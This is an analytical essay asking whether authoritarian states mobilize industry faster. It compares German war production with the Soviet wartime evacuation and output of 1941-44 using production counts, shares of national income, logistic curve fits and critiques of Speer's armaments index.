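# Do Authoritarian States Mobilize Industry Faster? German War Production and the Soviet Evacuation of 1941

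## The question, the two war economies and how speed is measured

Industrial mobilization is the redirection of a country's labour, materials and factories from civilian use to war or another goal of the state. People often assume that a centralized regime, in which a small leadership can direct resources without the consent of a legislature, courts or owners, can mobilize much faster than a democracy. Some readers find the same assumption in scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which China redirects its industry faster than any democracy could. The Second World War allows a test because two dictatorships, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, mobilized against each other in the same years to produce much the same weapons. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, Mark Harrison (2000) found that Soviet war production (the output of weapons, ammunition and military vehicles)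 was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak in the last quarter of 1942, 18 months before German production began to peak.

If centralization alone determined how fast a country mobilized, Germany and the Soviet Union should have moved at a similar pace. The Soviet Union did not start from a better position. On Harrison's figures, the two had similar numbers of people in industry, construction and transport (18.6 million in Germany and 20 million in the Soviet Union), but Soviet output per industrial worker was roughly 80 per cent of the German level by an older estimate and at most 40 per cent by a newer one. German leaders had also planned the war, which took Soviet leaders by surprise. Comparing the two countries can therefore provide evidence against the claim that centralization is enough for speed, but it cannot establish whether centralization helps, which requires a comparison with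 democracies such as Britain and the United States.

### Two chronologies

German rearmament began in 1933, the year Hitler took power, when an aviation ministry under Hermann Göring started to build up an air force. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, calculated that Germany procured as many combat munitions between 1935 and 1939 as all its later enemies combined, and that military spending took a sixth of its national income in 1938. In 1936 Göring also took charge of the Four-Year Plan, whose core task was to replace imports that a blockade could cut off by mining domestic iron ore, making oil from coal and producing synthetic rubber. These programmes absorbed 60 per cent of German industrial investment from 1937 to 1939.

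War followed in September 1939. Only a month earlier, the high command of the armed forces had complained that mobilization plans were complete only for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil. Germany still overran much of Europe, and in June 1941 it attacked the Soviet Union. In December the Red Army stopped the advance near Moscow and the United States entered the war. The armaments minister, Fritz Todt, died in an accident in February 1942, and Albert Speer succeeded him. Many historians credit Speer's reforms for the later boom. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) recount in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* that the ministry's index of arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and its peak in July 1944. Heavy bombing and invasion from east and west then brought the economy down.

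Soviet leaders began preparing earlier, and for a different reason. Harrison (2003), in his encyclopedia entry on the Soviet war economy, dates the start to the mid-1920s, when there was no immediate threat of war but the fate of the Russian Empire was a recent memory. In the First World War, Russian industry had switched to munitions and stopped supplying the countryside with goods. Peasants then stopped selling food, and hunger in the towns and the army ended in collapse. Stalin wanted to prevent this from happening again. The first five-year plan, from 1928, forced the growth of heavy industry, and the collectivization of farms gave the state control over the harvest. Between 1928 and 1940 the stock of plant and machinery in Soviet metallurgy and machine-building grew more than eightfold. The defence industry's share of industrial investment was 3.3 per cent in 1928/29 and was planned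 to exceed 30 per cent in 1941.

Two days after Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the Soviet government created the Evacuation Council to direct the removal of machinery, workers and other civilians from the threatened west. A first wave of evacuation lasted until the end of December, and a second ran through the summer and autumn of 1942. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, puts the number of large defence enterprises moved at 1,523. Total output on the territory Moscow still controlled fell by a third, and by 1942 the output of food, fuels and metals had dropped by half or more. Weapons production, however, approached its peak in the last months of 1942, as the battle of Stalingrad turned, and by 1943 three-fifths of the country's total output went to the war.

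### Who gave the orders

Most German factories stayed privately owned, so the state needed a legal means of directing them. Temin (1991) reports in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s* that officials signed long-term contracts with industry groups to buy their output at fixed prices, backed by the threat of takeover. When the aircraft manufacturer Junkers refused to follow the government's wishes in 1934, it took over his plant and compensated him. In 1937 Göring founded a state-owned industrial group, the Hermann Göring Works, partly to make further threats of takeover believable. Temin concludes that private ownership made little difference to many decisions.

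Buchheim and Scherner (2006), by contrast, argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that firms kept ample room to plan their own production and investment, and that even for war projects the state usually offered a choice of contracts instead of using force. Chapters in *German Industry in the Nazi Period* (2008), edited by Buchheim, likewise describe a regime that tried to steer firms by changing business conditions and never built a centrally planned economy. The historian Peter Hayes dismisses such propositions as "half-truths", since one state intervention can lead to the next even in an economy without a central plan.

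Hitler did not need the consent of a legislature or independent courts, but these historians disagree about how far he needed the consent of owners. If Buchheim and Scherner are right, Germany is a less pure case of a centralized regime, and its slowness is somewhat weaker evidence against the assumption.

Whichever view is right, authority at the top was divided. Harrison lists Göring as responsible for aircraft and the Four-Year Plan, Walther Funk for the economics ministry, General Georg Thomas for procurement under the high command, and Todt, then Speer, for armaments. Temin notes that the Four-Year Plan's office competed with the older ministries for resources rather than replacing them. Speer never controlled the allocation of labour, and he gained direct authority over aircraft production only in March 1944.

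The Soviet state owned its industry outright. Gosplan, the central planning agency, drew up the plans and ministries passed quotas down to the enterprises, but control was looser in practice. In 1934 the planners calculated balances of supply and use for only 105 commodities, according to Temin, and managers made up the gaps by bartering with one another. According to one report of the time, Moscow had 2,500 provincial barter agents in 1930. The invasion loosened the system further. For the first eighteen months of the war, in Harrison's account, Stalin's circle ruled by emergency decree, with Beria in charge of armaments and ammunition, Malenkov of aircraft, Molotov of tanks and Kaganovich of the railways. Nobody systematically coordinated these fields with each other or with the civilian economy until a new Operations Bureau took over setting priorities near the end of 1942. Weapons output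 was already close to its peak by then, which complicates the claim that central planning explains Soviet speed.

### What "faster" can mean

Mobilization speed can be measured in several ways. The decision lag is the time from the event that calls for mobilization to the government's effective order. The conversion lag is the time from that order to a large and sustained rise in output. Much of the intuitive case that centralized regimes mobilize faster concerns the decision lag, since a dictator has no parliament to persuade. It is less clear why a decree should shorten the conversion lag, which comes from retooling plants and training workers.

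A third measure is the time to peak output, though the time to near-peak output, for instance to within 5 per cent of the maximum, is more useful. In the series that Harrison used, Soviet war production peaked in the third quarter of 1944 and German production in July 1944, so the two countries tie by date of peak. But Soviet production had been nearly flat for well over a year by then, while German production was still climbing.

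The last measure is the share of national income devoted to war. It shows how much a society gives up, and it can rise without weapons production rising as much.

An invented example shows how easily the ranking can change with the measure of speed. Suppose countries A and B face the same threat in month 0. A's government issues its order in month 2, arms output doubles by month 16, and output comes within 5 per cent of its peak in month 36. B's government waits until month 12 to issue its order, but output doubles by month 20 and comes within 5 per cent of its peak in month 30. Military spending rises from 20 per cent of national income beforehand to 50 per cent at the height of the war in A, and from 5 to 45 per cent in B.

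| Measure | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lag | 2 months | 12 months | A |
| Conversion lag | 14 months | 8 months | B |
| Threat to doubled output | 16 months | 20 months | A |
| Threat to near-peak output | 36 months | 30 months | B |
| Highest share of national income | 50% | 45% | A |
| Increase in that share | 30 points | 40 points | B |

A supporter of either country could pick three rows and win the argument.

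In the real cases, unlike in the example, it is hard to decide when to start counting. For the Soviet Union the natural date is 22 June 1941, and output was near its peak 15 to 18 months later. Germany chose its war, so no single event required it to mobilize. It took 58 months to reach its peak counting from September 1939 and 31 counting from the defeat before Moscow in December 1941, so it was slower than the Soviet Union either way. But if the count begins with the first five-year plan in 1928 and with German rearmament in 1933, the Soviet Union needed about fourteen years and Germany eleven. That would be an odd measure of wartime speed, but it shows how much Soviet conversion had taken place before Germany invaded. Harrison similarly notes that growth rates depend heavily on how far a country had already mobilized in peacetime.

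As with the invented countries, the ranking of the real ones depends on how shares of national income are compared. Harrison (1998) estimates in *The economics of World War II* that Germany devoted 70 per cent of its national income to the war in 1943, more than the Soviet Union (61 per cent) or Britain (55 per cent). But Germany ranks last by the largest shift within two years: the Soviet share rose 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942, while Britain's rose 38 and Germany's 29 between 1939 and 1941. On this measure, Britain, a democracy, mobilized faster than one of the two dictatorships, though Germany was already further along in 1939, at 23 per cent against Britain's 15.

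Differences of a few points between countries mean little, because these percentages depend heavily on how they are calculated. Soviet weapons became cheaper during the war and food more expensive, so the Soviet burden looks far lighter at current prices than at pre-war prices, which Harrison uses for his Soviet figures. In his 1988 study, he put Soviet military spending in 1943 at 76 per cent of net national product when he counted everything the war effort used, and at 58 per cent when he subtracted net imports, which included American aid. His later figure for the same year is only 61 per cent, compared with the earlier 76, because it is a share of gross product and draws on different Soviet estimates.

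A rising share does not guarantee more output either. Germany's share rose from 23 to 52 per cent between 1939 and 1941, while output per worker in its munitions industry fell by about a quarter.

### The evidence and its weak points

National production series, the broadest kind of evidence, measure output either by the number of weapons or by their value at fixed prices. A simple aircraft adds as much to a count as a complex one, and a valuation depends on which country's prices the statistician chooses.

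The most familiar monthly series for Germany, the armaments index, came from Speer's own ministry, which had an interest in the result. Budraß and colleagues point out that his officials set the index at 100 in two months of low output, which made every later month look better. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, go further and attribute the whole "miracle" to statistical manipulation. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the Secretary of War established in November 1944, conducted the chief Allied survey and summarized it in its *Over-all Report* (1945). Its investigators followed close behind the front to save records that might otherwise have disappeared, but the Survey's *Summary Report* acknowledges that they had no access to targets in Russian-held territory.

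Company audits give more direct evidence of what happened in factories. Budraß and colleagues worked mainly from the annual reports of a state-owned auditing firm, which recorded costs, prices, workforces and sometimes every machine a company had bought. The seven companies they studied made up about half of the German aircraft industry, but Budraß and colleagues caution that aircraft makers may not have been typical of arms producers.

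Soviet evacuation records are patchy because officials were moving people and industrial equipment during a retreat. Edwards reports that current estimates of civilian evacuees run from 17 to 25 million.

Comparative studies of regime type address the question most directly but have the fewest cases. Harrison found good continuous series for only five great-power war efforts: those of the Soviet Union, the United States and Germany in the Second World War, and of Britain in each world war. Those countries differed in wealth, size and distance from the fighting as well as in form of government.

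## What national production figures show about the speed of mobilization

### Weapons counted in units

Factory output is the simplest way to compare the two dictatorships. According to Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union built 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery on a tank chassis) in 1942, while Germany built 6,200. The Soviet Union also built 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600, and about three times as many rifles and artillery pieces. Germany built more only in naval vessels, with 244 submarines to 19 large Soviet warships.

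Output in the two countries had been much closer in 1940, when the Soviet Union built 2,800 tanks and 8,300 combat aircraft and Germany built 2,200 tanks and 6,600 combat aircraft. By 1944 Germany was building somewhat more aircraft, artillery, rifles and machine guns than the Soviet Union, though still far fewer tanks. Much of the Soviet lead therefore came from raising output sooner, which mattered because the fighting on the eastern front was very evenly balanced from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1943.

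Comparing each country's 1942 output with that of its own best year helps separate the speed of mobilization from its scale. The percentages below are calculated from Harrison's German and Soviet counts and from the American and British counts in his 1998 overview.

| Output in 1942 as % of best year | Soviet Union | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | 100 | 48 | 65 | 27 |
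| Machine guns | 78 | 23 | 100 | 80 |
| Artillery | 98 | 28 | 90 | 85 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 85 | 34 | 100 | 70 |
| Combat aircraft | 65 | 34 | 78 | 34 |

By this measure Britain was about as far along as the Soviet Union in 1942, and Germany was well behind both. Britain built more combat aircraft than Germany in every year from 1940 to 1943, and more tanks in 1941 and 1942, although its economy had been about a fifth smaller before the war. The historian David Edgerton's explanation, as summarized by Broadberry and Harrison in *The Economics of the Second World War*, is that Britain was rich, controlled the sea and could import a great deal while exporting very little.

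The American column is harder to interpret because the United States entered the war only in December 1941. In 1942, its first full year at war, it built 27,000 tanks, more than the Soviet Union. Its percentage for aircraft is low because its later output was so large. In 1944 it built 74,100 combat aircraft, more than twice as many as either dictatorship.

Such counts ignore large differences in quality. The Soviet T-70 light tank weighed 10 tons and the German Panther 45. The American B-17 bomber could carry 5,800 kilograms of bombs, while the Soviet Pe-2 carried at most 1,000. Counts can also include weapons that were not ready for use. Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, quotes American army officers who warned in March 1942 that the country would have "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns". Focusing on ground weapons also overstates Soviet output relative to German output, because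 aircraft and ships made up 65 per cent of German arms production in July 1944 but only 33 per cent of Soviet production that year.

Some of the counts are uncertain too. Harrison's 1998 overview, which relies on an official Soviet history, puts Soviet production of machine pistols in 1942 at 1.5 million. His 2000 comparison, which relies on archival records, puts it at 570,000. The two works give nearly the same figures for tanks and aircraft.

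One way to account for differences in quality is to value all weapons at the same prices. Raymond Goldsmith, a former head of economics and planning at the US War Production Board, did this in 1946 using American munitions prices of 1944. In his estimates, which Harrison reproduced in 1988, the Soviet Union produced $11.5 billion of munitions in 1942 and Germany $8.5 billion. This Soviet lead of about a third is far smaller than the four-to-one ratio in tanks or the nearly two-to-one ratio in aircraft. But Soviet output still rose earlier, from $5 billion in 1940 to $8.5 billion in 1941, while German output stayed at $6 billion in both years.

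Goldsmith's estimates also support the British result. In 1942 Britain was already producing 82 per cent as much as in 1944, compared with 72 per cent for the Soviet Union, 50 for Germany and 48 for the United States. The Soviet figures are probably the least reliable of the four, because the Soviet government still kept its wartime statistics secret when Goldsmith was writing.

### Fitting curves to the rise in output

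Annual figures are too coarse to date a rise in output precisely. A country that doubles its production between January and December looks slower in an annual average than it was. For his comparison of five war efforts, Harrison therefore used quarterly or monthly series where he could find them. He also wanted a measure that depended less on how far each country had already rearmed, and he chose the logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then flattens out as it approaches a ceiling:

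y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is war production as a fraction of its measured wartime peak, e is the constant 2.718, and t is time in years from the peak, with earlier dates negative. The parameter k is the ceiling, so a value of 1.03 puts it 3 per cent above the measured peak. The parameter a moves the curve earlier or later, with output reaching half the ceiling at t = −a/b. The parameter b sets the curve's steepness. It is negative when output is rising, and a more negative value means a faster rise.

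It is easier to understand b when it is converted into the time output takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. Output is at 10 per cent when e^(a + bt) equals 9, and at 90 per cent when it equals 1/9, so the exponent, a + bt, has to fall by twice the natural logarithm of 9, which is 4.39. Since it falls by |b| every year, the rise takes 4.39/|b| years. The last column of the table is calculated this way, and the other figures are Harrison's.

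| War effort | Peak (t = 0) | k | a | b | Observations | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1943 | 1.08 | −2.31 | −1.80 | 42 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | 1918 | 1.07 | −2.89 | −1.56 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union | Third quarter of 1944 | 1.03 | −3.66 | −1.32 | 19 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | First quarter of 1944 | 1.08 | −2.55 | −1.01 | 16 | 4.4 |
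| Germany | July 1944 | 569 | 6.41 | −0.34 | 58 | Not meaningful |

Of the democracies, the United States mobilized about a year faster than the Soviet Union, and Britain in the Second World War about a year slower. Britain had a parliamentary government in both wars but mobilized a year and a half faster in one than in the other, so something other than the form of government must affect speed. Harrison considers the differences among the four successful fits small.

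The German fit is implausible, as Harrison points out, and two of its three parameters are not statistically significant. It implies a ceiling 569 times Germany's actual peak, and his parameters imply that output would have reached half of that ceiling early in 1963. The estimates are this extreme because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same as steady exponential growth. In effect, the fit describes output that grew by about 40 per cent a year and had not begun to level off by July 1944. The German figures from 1942 onwards come from the armaments index, so the defects of that index also affect the shape of the curve.

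The Soviet figure of 3.3 years may well be too long. Harrison's parameters put Soviet output in the last quarter of 1942 at 82 per cent of its peak, but by his own account it was within 5 per cent of the peak. The smooth curve evidently stretches out a more abrupt rise, so the Soviet Union's third place is uncertain.

Harrison estimated the three parameters of the British curve for the First World War from only five annual figures. The index behind it gives equal weight to rifles, guns, machine guns, tanks and aircraft. Because tanks did not exist in 1914, the index starts from a very low level, which probably makes the curve steeper. For the United States, he had only half-yearly figures before 1942 and counted each one six times to match the later monthly figures. The 42 American observations therefore contain only 27 separate figures, which makes the estimates look more certain than they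 are. He gives no margins of error for b, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union is larger than chance would produce.

Even a perfect estimate of b would not measure the decision lag, because a government could hesitate for three years and still produce a steep curve once it acted. The date at which output reached half the ceiling roughly indicates the whole delay. Harrison's parameters imply that the Soviet Union reached that point in early November 1941, less than five months after the invasion. The United States reached it around the start of September 1942, nine months after Pearl Harbor, and Britain in August 1941, 23 months after it declared war. The Soviet Union comes first on this measure, although its date is doubtful because the curve fits so poorly. The American delay also depends heavily on the starting date, and is 26 months rather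 than nine if counted from July 1940, when the American series begins.

The Soviet Union also started closer to its peak munitions output. On Goldsmith's valuation, its output in 1940, the last full year before the invasion, was 31 per cent of its 1944 level. American output in 1941 was 11 per cent of its 1944 level, and British output from 1935 to 1939 averaged about 5 per cent of its 1944 level. A country that starts closer to its peak can approach it sooner without converting factories any faster.

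### Shares of national income

Harrison estimated military shares of national income in 1988 and revised them in his 1998 overview. The table below gives both figures, the earlier one first. The earlier figures include supplies from abroad. The later ones tend to be lower because most are shares of gross product, which does not deduct wear and tear on machinery and buildings.

| Military share of national income, % (1988 / 1998 estimate) | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany |
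|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | – / – | 7 / – | – / – | 17 / – |
| 1939 | 1 / 1 | 16 / 15 | – / – | 25 / 23 |
| 1940 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 44 | 20 / 17 | 44 / 40 |
| 1941 | 13 / 11 | 55 / 53 | – / 28 | 56 / 52 |
| 1942 | 36 / 31 | 54 / 52 | 75 / 61 | 69 / 64 |
| 1943 | 47 / 42 | 57 / 55 | 76 / 61 | 76 / 70 |
| 1944 | 47 / 42 | 56 / 53 | 69 / 53 | – / – |
| 1945 | – / – | 47 / – | – / – | – / – |

The Soviet figures changed most. Harrison acknowledged that he had derived the 1988 figures "loosely" from American studies of the 1960s. He replaced them in *The Soviet Union* (1998), where he described the old ones as the product of "crudely adjusted official data and guesswork". He built the new estimates of Soviet output from more than 250 series for individual products and new evidence from wartime archives.

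The shares rank the countries differently from the logistic curves. The United States falls from first place to third, because its largest two-year shift in the 1998 figures was 31 or 32 percentage points, just above Germany's 29 but well below the Soviet and British shifts. The only results common to both methods are that the Soviet Union was faster than Britain in the Second World War and that Germany came last.

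Whether Britain or the United States ranks higher depends on which country gets credit for American aid. Harrison's 1988 shares without net imports credit it to the United States. The largest two-year rise calculated from these shares was 46 percentage points in the Soviet Union, 39 in the United States, 33 in Britain and 20 in Germany. The Soviet Union still ranks first and Germany last, but the United States moves ahead of Britain.

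Harrison also gives figures for two other authoritarian states, Italy and Japan. Italy's largest two-year shift was 15 points, less than that of any of the four powers above. Japan's was 43 points, but it came between 1942 and 1944, when Japan was already doing badly in the war. In the three years before that, Japan's share had risen only from 22 to 33 per cent. The authoritarian states are thus spread across the whole range of shifts.

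The Soviet lead also partly reflects a fall in income, which raises the military share even if spending stays the same. Soviet income fell by 34 per cent between 1940 and 1942. Harrison's series for total output can be used to measure the rise in military spending against each country's income at the start of the two years instead. By this rough arithmetic, the Soviet Union drops from first place to last. Its rise shrinks from 44 points to 23, because 61 per cent of income in 1942 equalled only about 40 per cent of income in 1940. In the other countries, where economies were growing, the rise increases to about 49 points in Britain, 43 in the United States and 33 in Germany.

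This second ranking is no fairer than the first. Losing territory to an invader lowers the Soviet Union's position in it, while the same loss raises the Soviet Union's position in the ranking by ordinary shares. The Soviet government more than doubled real military spending while the country's income shrank, which is remarkable for a poor country. In his 2019 lecture slides, Harrison plots the rise in the military share during the first year of war against income per head for six powers, and the Soviet Union lies far above the trend. He treats communist dictatorship as a possible factor. But the Soviet Union was also the only one of the six to face a massive invasion that year, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

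Germany, by contrast, devoted one of the highest shares of national income to the war, but its weapons output lagged. This may be partly because so much of the money went to soldiers. Harrison estimates that in 1941 Germany spent 0.8 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay, while Britain spent 3.4 pounds for every pound. Some of this gap reflects Britain's greater emphasis on ships and aircraft, which cost more per serviceman. Even so, the share of German workers in arms, engineering, chemicals and related industries rose only from 14.1 to 14.2 per cent between 1939 and 1943. Harrison cautions that this share does not capture the many workers who switched from civilian to war production within these industries.

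### Invasion, conquest and the number of cases

The war also affected the four economies very differently. By 1942 the Soviet Union had lost territory that before the war held 62 million of its people and produced more than a third of its output. Germany gained territory, and Harrison reports that it extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. The number of foreign labourers and prisoners of war in German arms production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up about a third of its workforce.

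The German weapon counts leave out production in occupied countries, notably Czechoslovakia, so they understate what was available to the German army. Including it would probably not close a four-to-one gap in tanks. On the whole, allowing for conquest and occupation makes the Soviet performance look more impressive and the German one worse.

It also makes the comparison with the democracies harder to interpret. No army invaded Britain or the continental United States, and both could expand arms production partly by using workers who were unemployed and factories that were idle when mobilization began. Soviet industry was already short of labour and materials before the war, so faster rearmament had to leave less for civilians. American production may therefore have risen steeply more because of wealth, spare capacity and distance from the fighting than because of democracy.

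American mobilization was not especially well organized either. In Harrison's account, the huge increase in war production during the first year was almost entirely unregulated, with government agencies competing against one another and against private firms for resources. By the middle of 1942, the government had issued war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941. A coherent system took eighteen months to emerge, and the United States never adopted compulsory direction of industrial labour. The fastest rise in the set thus occurred under weak central control, but in an economy rich enough to withstand costly mistakes.

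Economic warfare complicates the comparison between Britain and Germany. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, describe how the two countries blockaded and bombed each other throughout the war. Allied bombs on Germany eventually outweighed German bombs on Britain by more than 25 to 1. Harrison and Voth argue that German war production began to fall once the government could extract no further sacrifices from civilians. If so, the war stopped German growth in July 1944, which may be why no sensible logistic ceiling fits the data. Without the bombing, Germany's peak output would probably have been higher, and its 1942 output an even smaller fraction of the peak.

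Finally, Harrison's ranking of steepness has only five cases, and Britain supplies two of them, which makes the sample effectively even smaller. If Germany takes last place, the two dictatorships stand third and fifth. Two of the ten ways to assign their places would put them this low or lower, so a result like this would turn up one time in five even if the form of government made no difference to speed. The ranking does not support the belief that dictatorships mobilize much faster, but it is also far too weak to establish that democracies do.

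## Germany's late peak in the ministry's statistics and the Allied post-war surveys

Rolf Wagenführ's statisticians in Speer's ministry produced the armaments index, which supplies Harrison's German figures from 1942 onwards. In 1945, when Allied investigators tried to explain why German output had peaked so late, they relied on papers and officials from the same ministry. Their explanation matters for comparing regimes. If Hitler's government did not try to mobilize fully until 1942, the late peak is poor evidence about how fast a dictatorship can convert its industry. If it tried from 1939 and failed, the late peak counts against the idea that central power speeds up mobilization.

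### How the ministry measured output

According to Budraß and colleagues, the statisticians generally weighted weapons by their prices in 1943, so that a warship, a tank or a shell counted in proportion to its cost. They measured aircraft output by the weight of the bombers and fighters. For the goods valued by price, the calculation amounts to:

index = 100 × Σ(p × q) / Σ(p × q₀)

Here p is the 1943 price of a weapon, q is the number produced in a given month, q₀ is its average monthly production in January and February 1942, and Σ sums over all types of weapon. Because p stays fixed, inflation cannot raise the index.

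| Month | Armaments index |
|---|---|
| January–February 1942 (average) | 100 |
| March 1942 | 129 |
| July 1942 | 153 |
| December 1942 | 181 |
| March 1943 | 216 |
| July 1943 | 229 |
| February 1944 | 231 |
| July 1944 | 322 |
| December 1944 | 263 |

Output rose in two bursts, with a nearly flat stretch of about a year between them. It had already doubled by February 1943, 14 months after the defeat outside Moscow. Without the second burst, Germany would have been within 5 per cent of its peak by May 1943, 17 months after Moscow. The Soviet Union took about as long after the invasion. Germany's reputation for a late peak therefore depends heavily on the rise in output between February and July 1944, and on counting from 1939.

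### Four defects of the index

The monthly figures partly support Budraß and colleagues' complaint that the two base months were weak. The index jumped from 97 in February 1942 to 129 in March, Speer's first full month in office, when hardly any reform can have reached the factories. Output in July 1944 was two and a half times the March level and more than three times the level of the base months. But the index averaged 98 in 1941, so the base months were not unusually weak compared with the year before. The larger problem is that 1941 was itself a poor year. Scherner and Streb revised the output series and found that output expanded continuously except in 1941, when domestic arms production and output per worker both fell.

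Starting the index in 1942 also left out earlier growth. Budraß and colleagues point out that arms output had risen significantly between 1938 and 1940. The ministry's planning office had a separate series for weapons and ammunition that goes back to September 1939. Weapons output roughly doubled between the last months of 1939 and July 1941, then fell by a third by December. With early 1942 as 100, ammunition output reached 178 in July 1940, just after the defeat of France, and 319 in July 1944. It had more than tripled since early 1942 but was only 1.8 times its level of four years earlier.

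The index is also flawed because it includes weapons made in occupied countries. In occupied Poland, production for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. The aircraft company ATG received wings from Prague and Amsterdam, and French firms built Junkers transport planes. The effect on the total was probably modest. In *Disintegration*, a chapter of *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze (2006) puts deliveries from France, Belgium, the Netherlands, occupied Poland, Denmark, Norway and Serbia at 9.3 per cent of arms production in 1943. Even if these countries had supplied nothing in early 1942, removing their share would lower the 1943 average only from 222 to about 201. The correction should be somewhat larger because Tooze's list leaves out the Czech lands.

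The statisticians also counted repaired equipment together with new. If a hypothetical factory built 100 aircraft and repaired 10 in one month, and later built 150 and repaired 60 in a month, its output of new aircraft would have risen by 50 per cent. Counting new and repaired aircraft equally would show a rise of 91 per cent. The repair department at Junkers was booming in 1942/43, but Budraß and colleagues do not estimate how much repairs added to the index as a whole.

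The ministry's choice to value weapons at 1943 prices may instead have made total growth look slower. Prices usually fall most for goods that factories start to mass-produce. If this happened with German weapons, 1943 prices gave the fastest-growing types less weight than pre-war prices would have.

Budraß and colleagues have no doubt that German firms produced far more arms in 1944 than in 1942. Scherner and Streb also accept this increase but find no sudden break when Speer took office.

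### What Speer changed

The case for Speer rests largely on output per worker. By Wagenführ's rough estimates, arms production tripled between January 1942 and July 1944, while the number of people making arms in Germany grew by only 30 per cent. Output per worker would then have risen to 2.3 times its earlier level. Wagenführ conceded that this might be too high, because his figures included goods from occupied countries but not the workers who made them.

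Historians usually explain the increase by reforms that Budraß and colleagues summarize. Speer's ministry cut the number of weapon types, so that a factory could make one model in long runs and spread its fixed costs over more units. It also allowed fewer small design changes, which had forced firms to adapt their equipment. Although the armed forces objected, it saved labour by dropping polishing, lacquering and other finishing work that added nothing to a weapon's destructive power. It also made firms share their methods in new committees, so that weaker producers could copy better ones. This sharing may have spread flow production, in which a product moves through a fixed sequence of work stations.

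Firms also needed a reason to cut costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the state repaid a producer's actual costs and added a percentage as profit. Suppose a gun costs 10,000 marks to make and the profit is 10 per cent. The firm earns 1,000 marks, but if it cuts the cost by 2,000 marks, its profit falls to 800. Under a fixed price of 11,000 marks, the same saving raises its profit to 3,000 marks, less any share the state takes. In May 1942, the government ordered a general switch from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts. The historian Richard Overy doubts that firms would have used Speer's other reforms to become more efficient without this change. According to Tooze, Speer also opposed attempts by the finance ministry and the price commissioner to take excess profits in 1942, because he wanted to maximize output.

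Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of arms output, and Speer had no direct control over them until March 1944. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran procurement at the aviation ministry, fended off every attempt to reduce his responsibility. This makes aircraft a rough control group for the effect of Speer's management. In 1943, the aircraft part of the index averaged 216 and the whole index 222, so aircraft output grew almost as fast as total arms output without Speer in charge of it. The comparison is imperfect, since Speer set the wider framework for Milch's plans and Milch could have adopted similar reforms on his own. But the order on fixed prices cannot explain the growth in aircraft output, because company audits show that aircraft makers had worked under fixed-price contracts since 1937.

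### The Allied surveys and the Blitzkrieg economy thesis

During the war, Germany's opponents assumed it had mobilized early and completely. Milward (1966), in *Die deutsche Kriegswirtschaft 1939-1945*, cites a June 1942 report in which Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare compared the German economy to an army late in a battle, with all its reserves committed. The ministry believed German arms output had peaked in 1941, and the growth of 1943 and 1944 came as a shock.

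The United States Strategic Bombing Survey made the first serious correction. Its economists studied captured records and could also question the officials who had run the war economy. They published their main economic report, *The effects of strategic bombing on the German war economy*, in October 1945. By Milward's account, they found that Germany had armed "in width" but not "in depth". It had built up a large stock of finished weapons without investing in the factories and machinery needed to outproduce richer opponents in a long war. In 1941 it still had considerable unused reserves.

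Two economists soon made these findings widely known. Nicholas Kaldor published part of the Survey's material in "The German War Economy" (1946), where he called Speer's administration "the single great success which the German war economy can record". Burton Klein, who had worked for the Survey, gave the evidence at greater length in *Germany's Economic Preparations for War* (1959). He calculated that more than half of German investment from 1933 to 1938 went neither to military installations nor to basic industries. Each year the state spent more on government buildings and roads than on mining, transport and steel. Both men drew on the Survey's files and interrogations, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

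Milward used records from Speer's ministry and from the economic office of the armed forces' high command. He accepted most of Klein's picture but objected to one use of it, the claim that Hitler had never intended to fight. Defence spending had risen from 3.2 per cent of gross national product in 1933 to 18.1 per cent in 1938. In Milward's view, Germany did have a war economy before 1939, but one designed for short wars. This is the Blitzkrieg economy thesis, which can be set out as an argument:

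1. Hitler planned a series of short wars, each against an isolated opponent with a weaker economy than Germany's.
2. Short wars required a stock of finished weapons and the ability to switch quickly from making one kind to another. They did not require years of investment in new capacity.
3. Full mobilization would have lowered civilian living standards and forced competing officials to hand over power to a central ministry, and Hitler wanted to avoid both.
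4. Arms output therefore stayed limited and civilian consumption high until the winter of 1941–42, when the failure to defeat the Soviet Union ruled out a short war. Output then rose quickly.

The conclusion is that Germany mobilized late because its leaders decided late. Most of the delay was decision lag, and the conversion lag that followed was short.

Milward thought short wars suited Germany for several reasons. Coal was the only major raw material for war that it had in abundance. It depended on Sweden for about ten million tonnes of iron ore a year, and its reserves of copper and tin had run out by the spring of 1939. Stockpiles could cover such gaps in a short campaign but not in a long war. Milward estimated that Germany could deal with its immediate neighbours using about 2,000 aircraft and 70 divisions if diplomacy kept its opponents apart.

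Production figures from the early war years fit the idea of switching reasonably well. Milward describes a push for vehicles and mobile weapons before the attack on France, for ships and aircraft against Britain, and for general army equipment before the invasion of the Soviet Union. Ammunition output fell from 178 in July 1940 to 98 in December, while weapons output rose slightly. The fall in weapons output in late 1941 also fits. Milward reports that the government cut military production because it expected to defeat the Soviet Union soon. Scherner and Streb suspect instead that output fell temporarily in 1941 because firms were moving work to outside suppliers and installing more machinery. We cannot tell from output figures alone which explanation is right.

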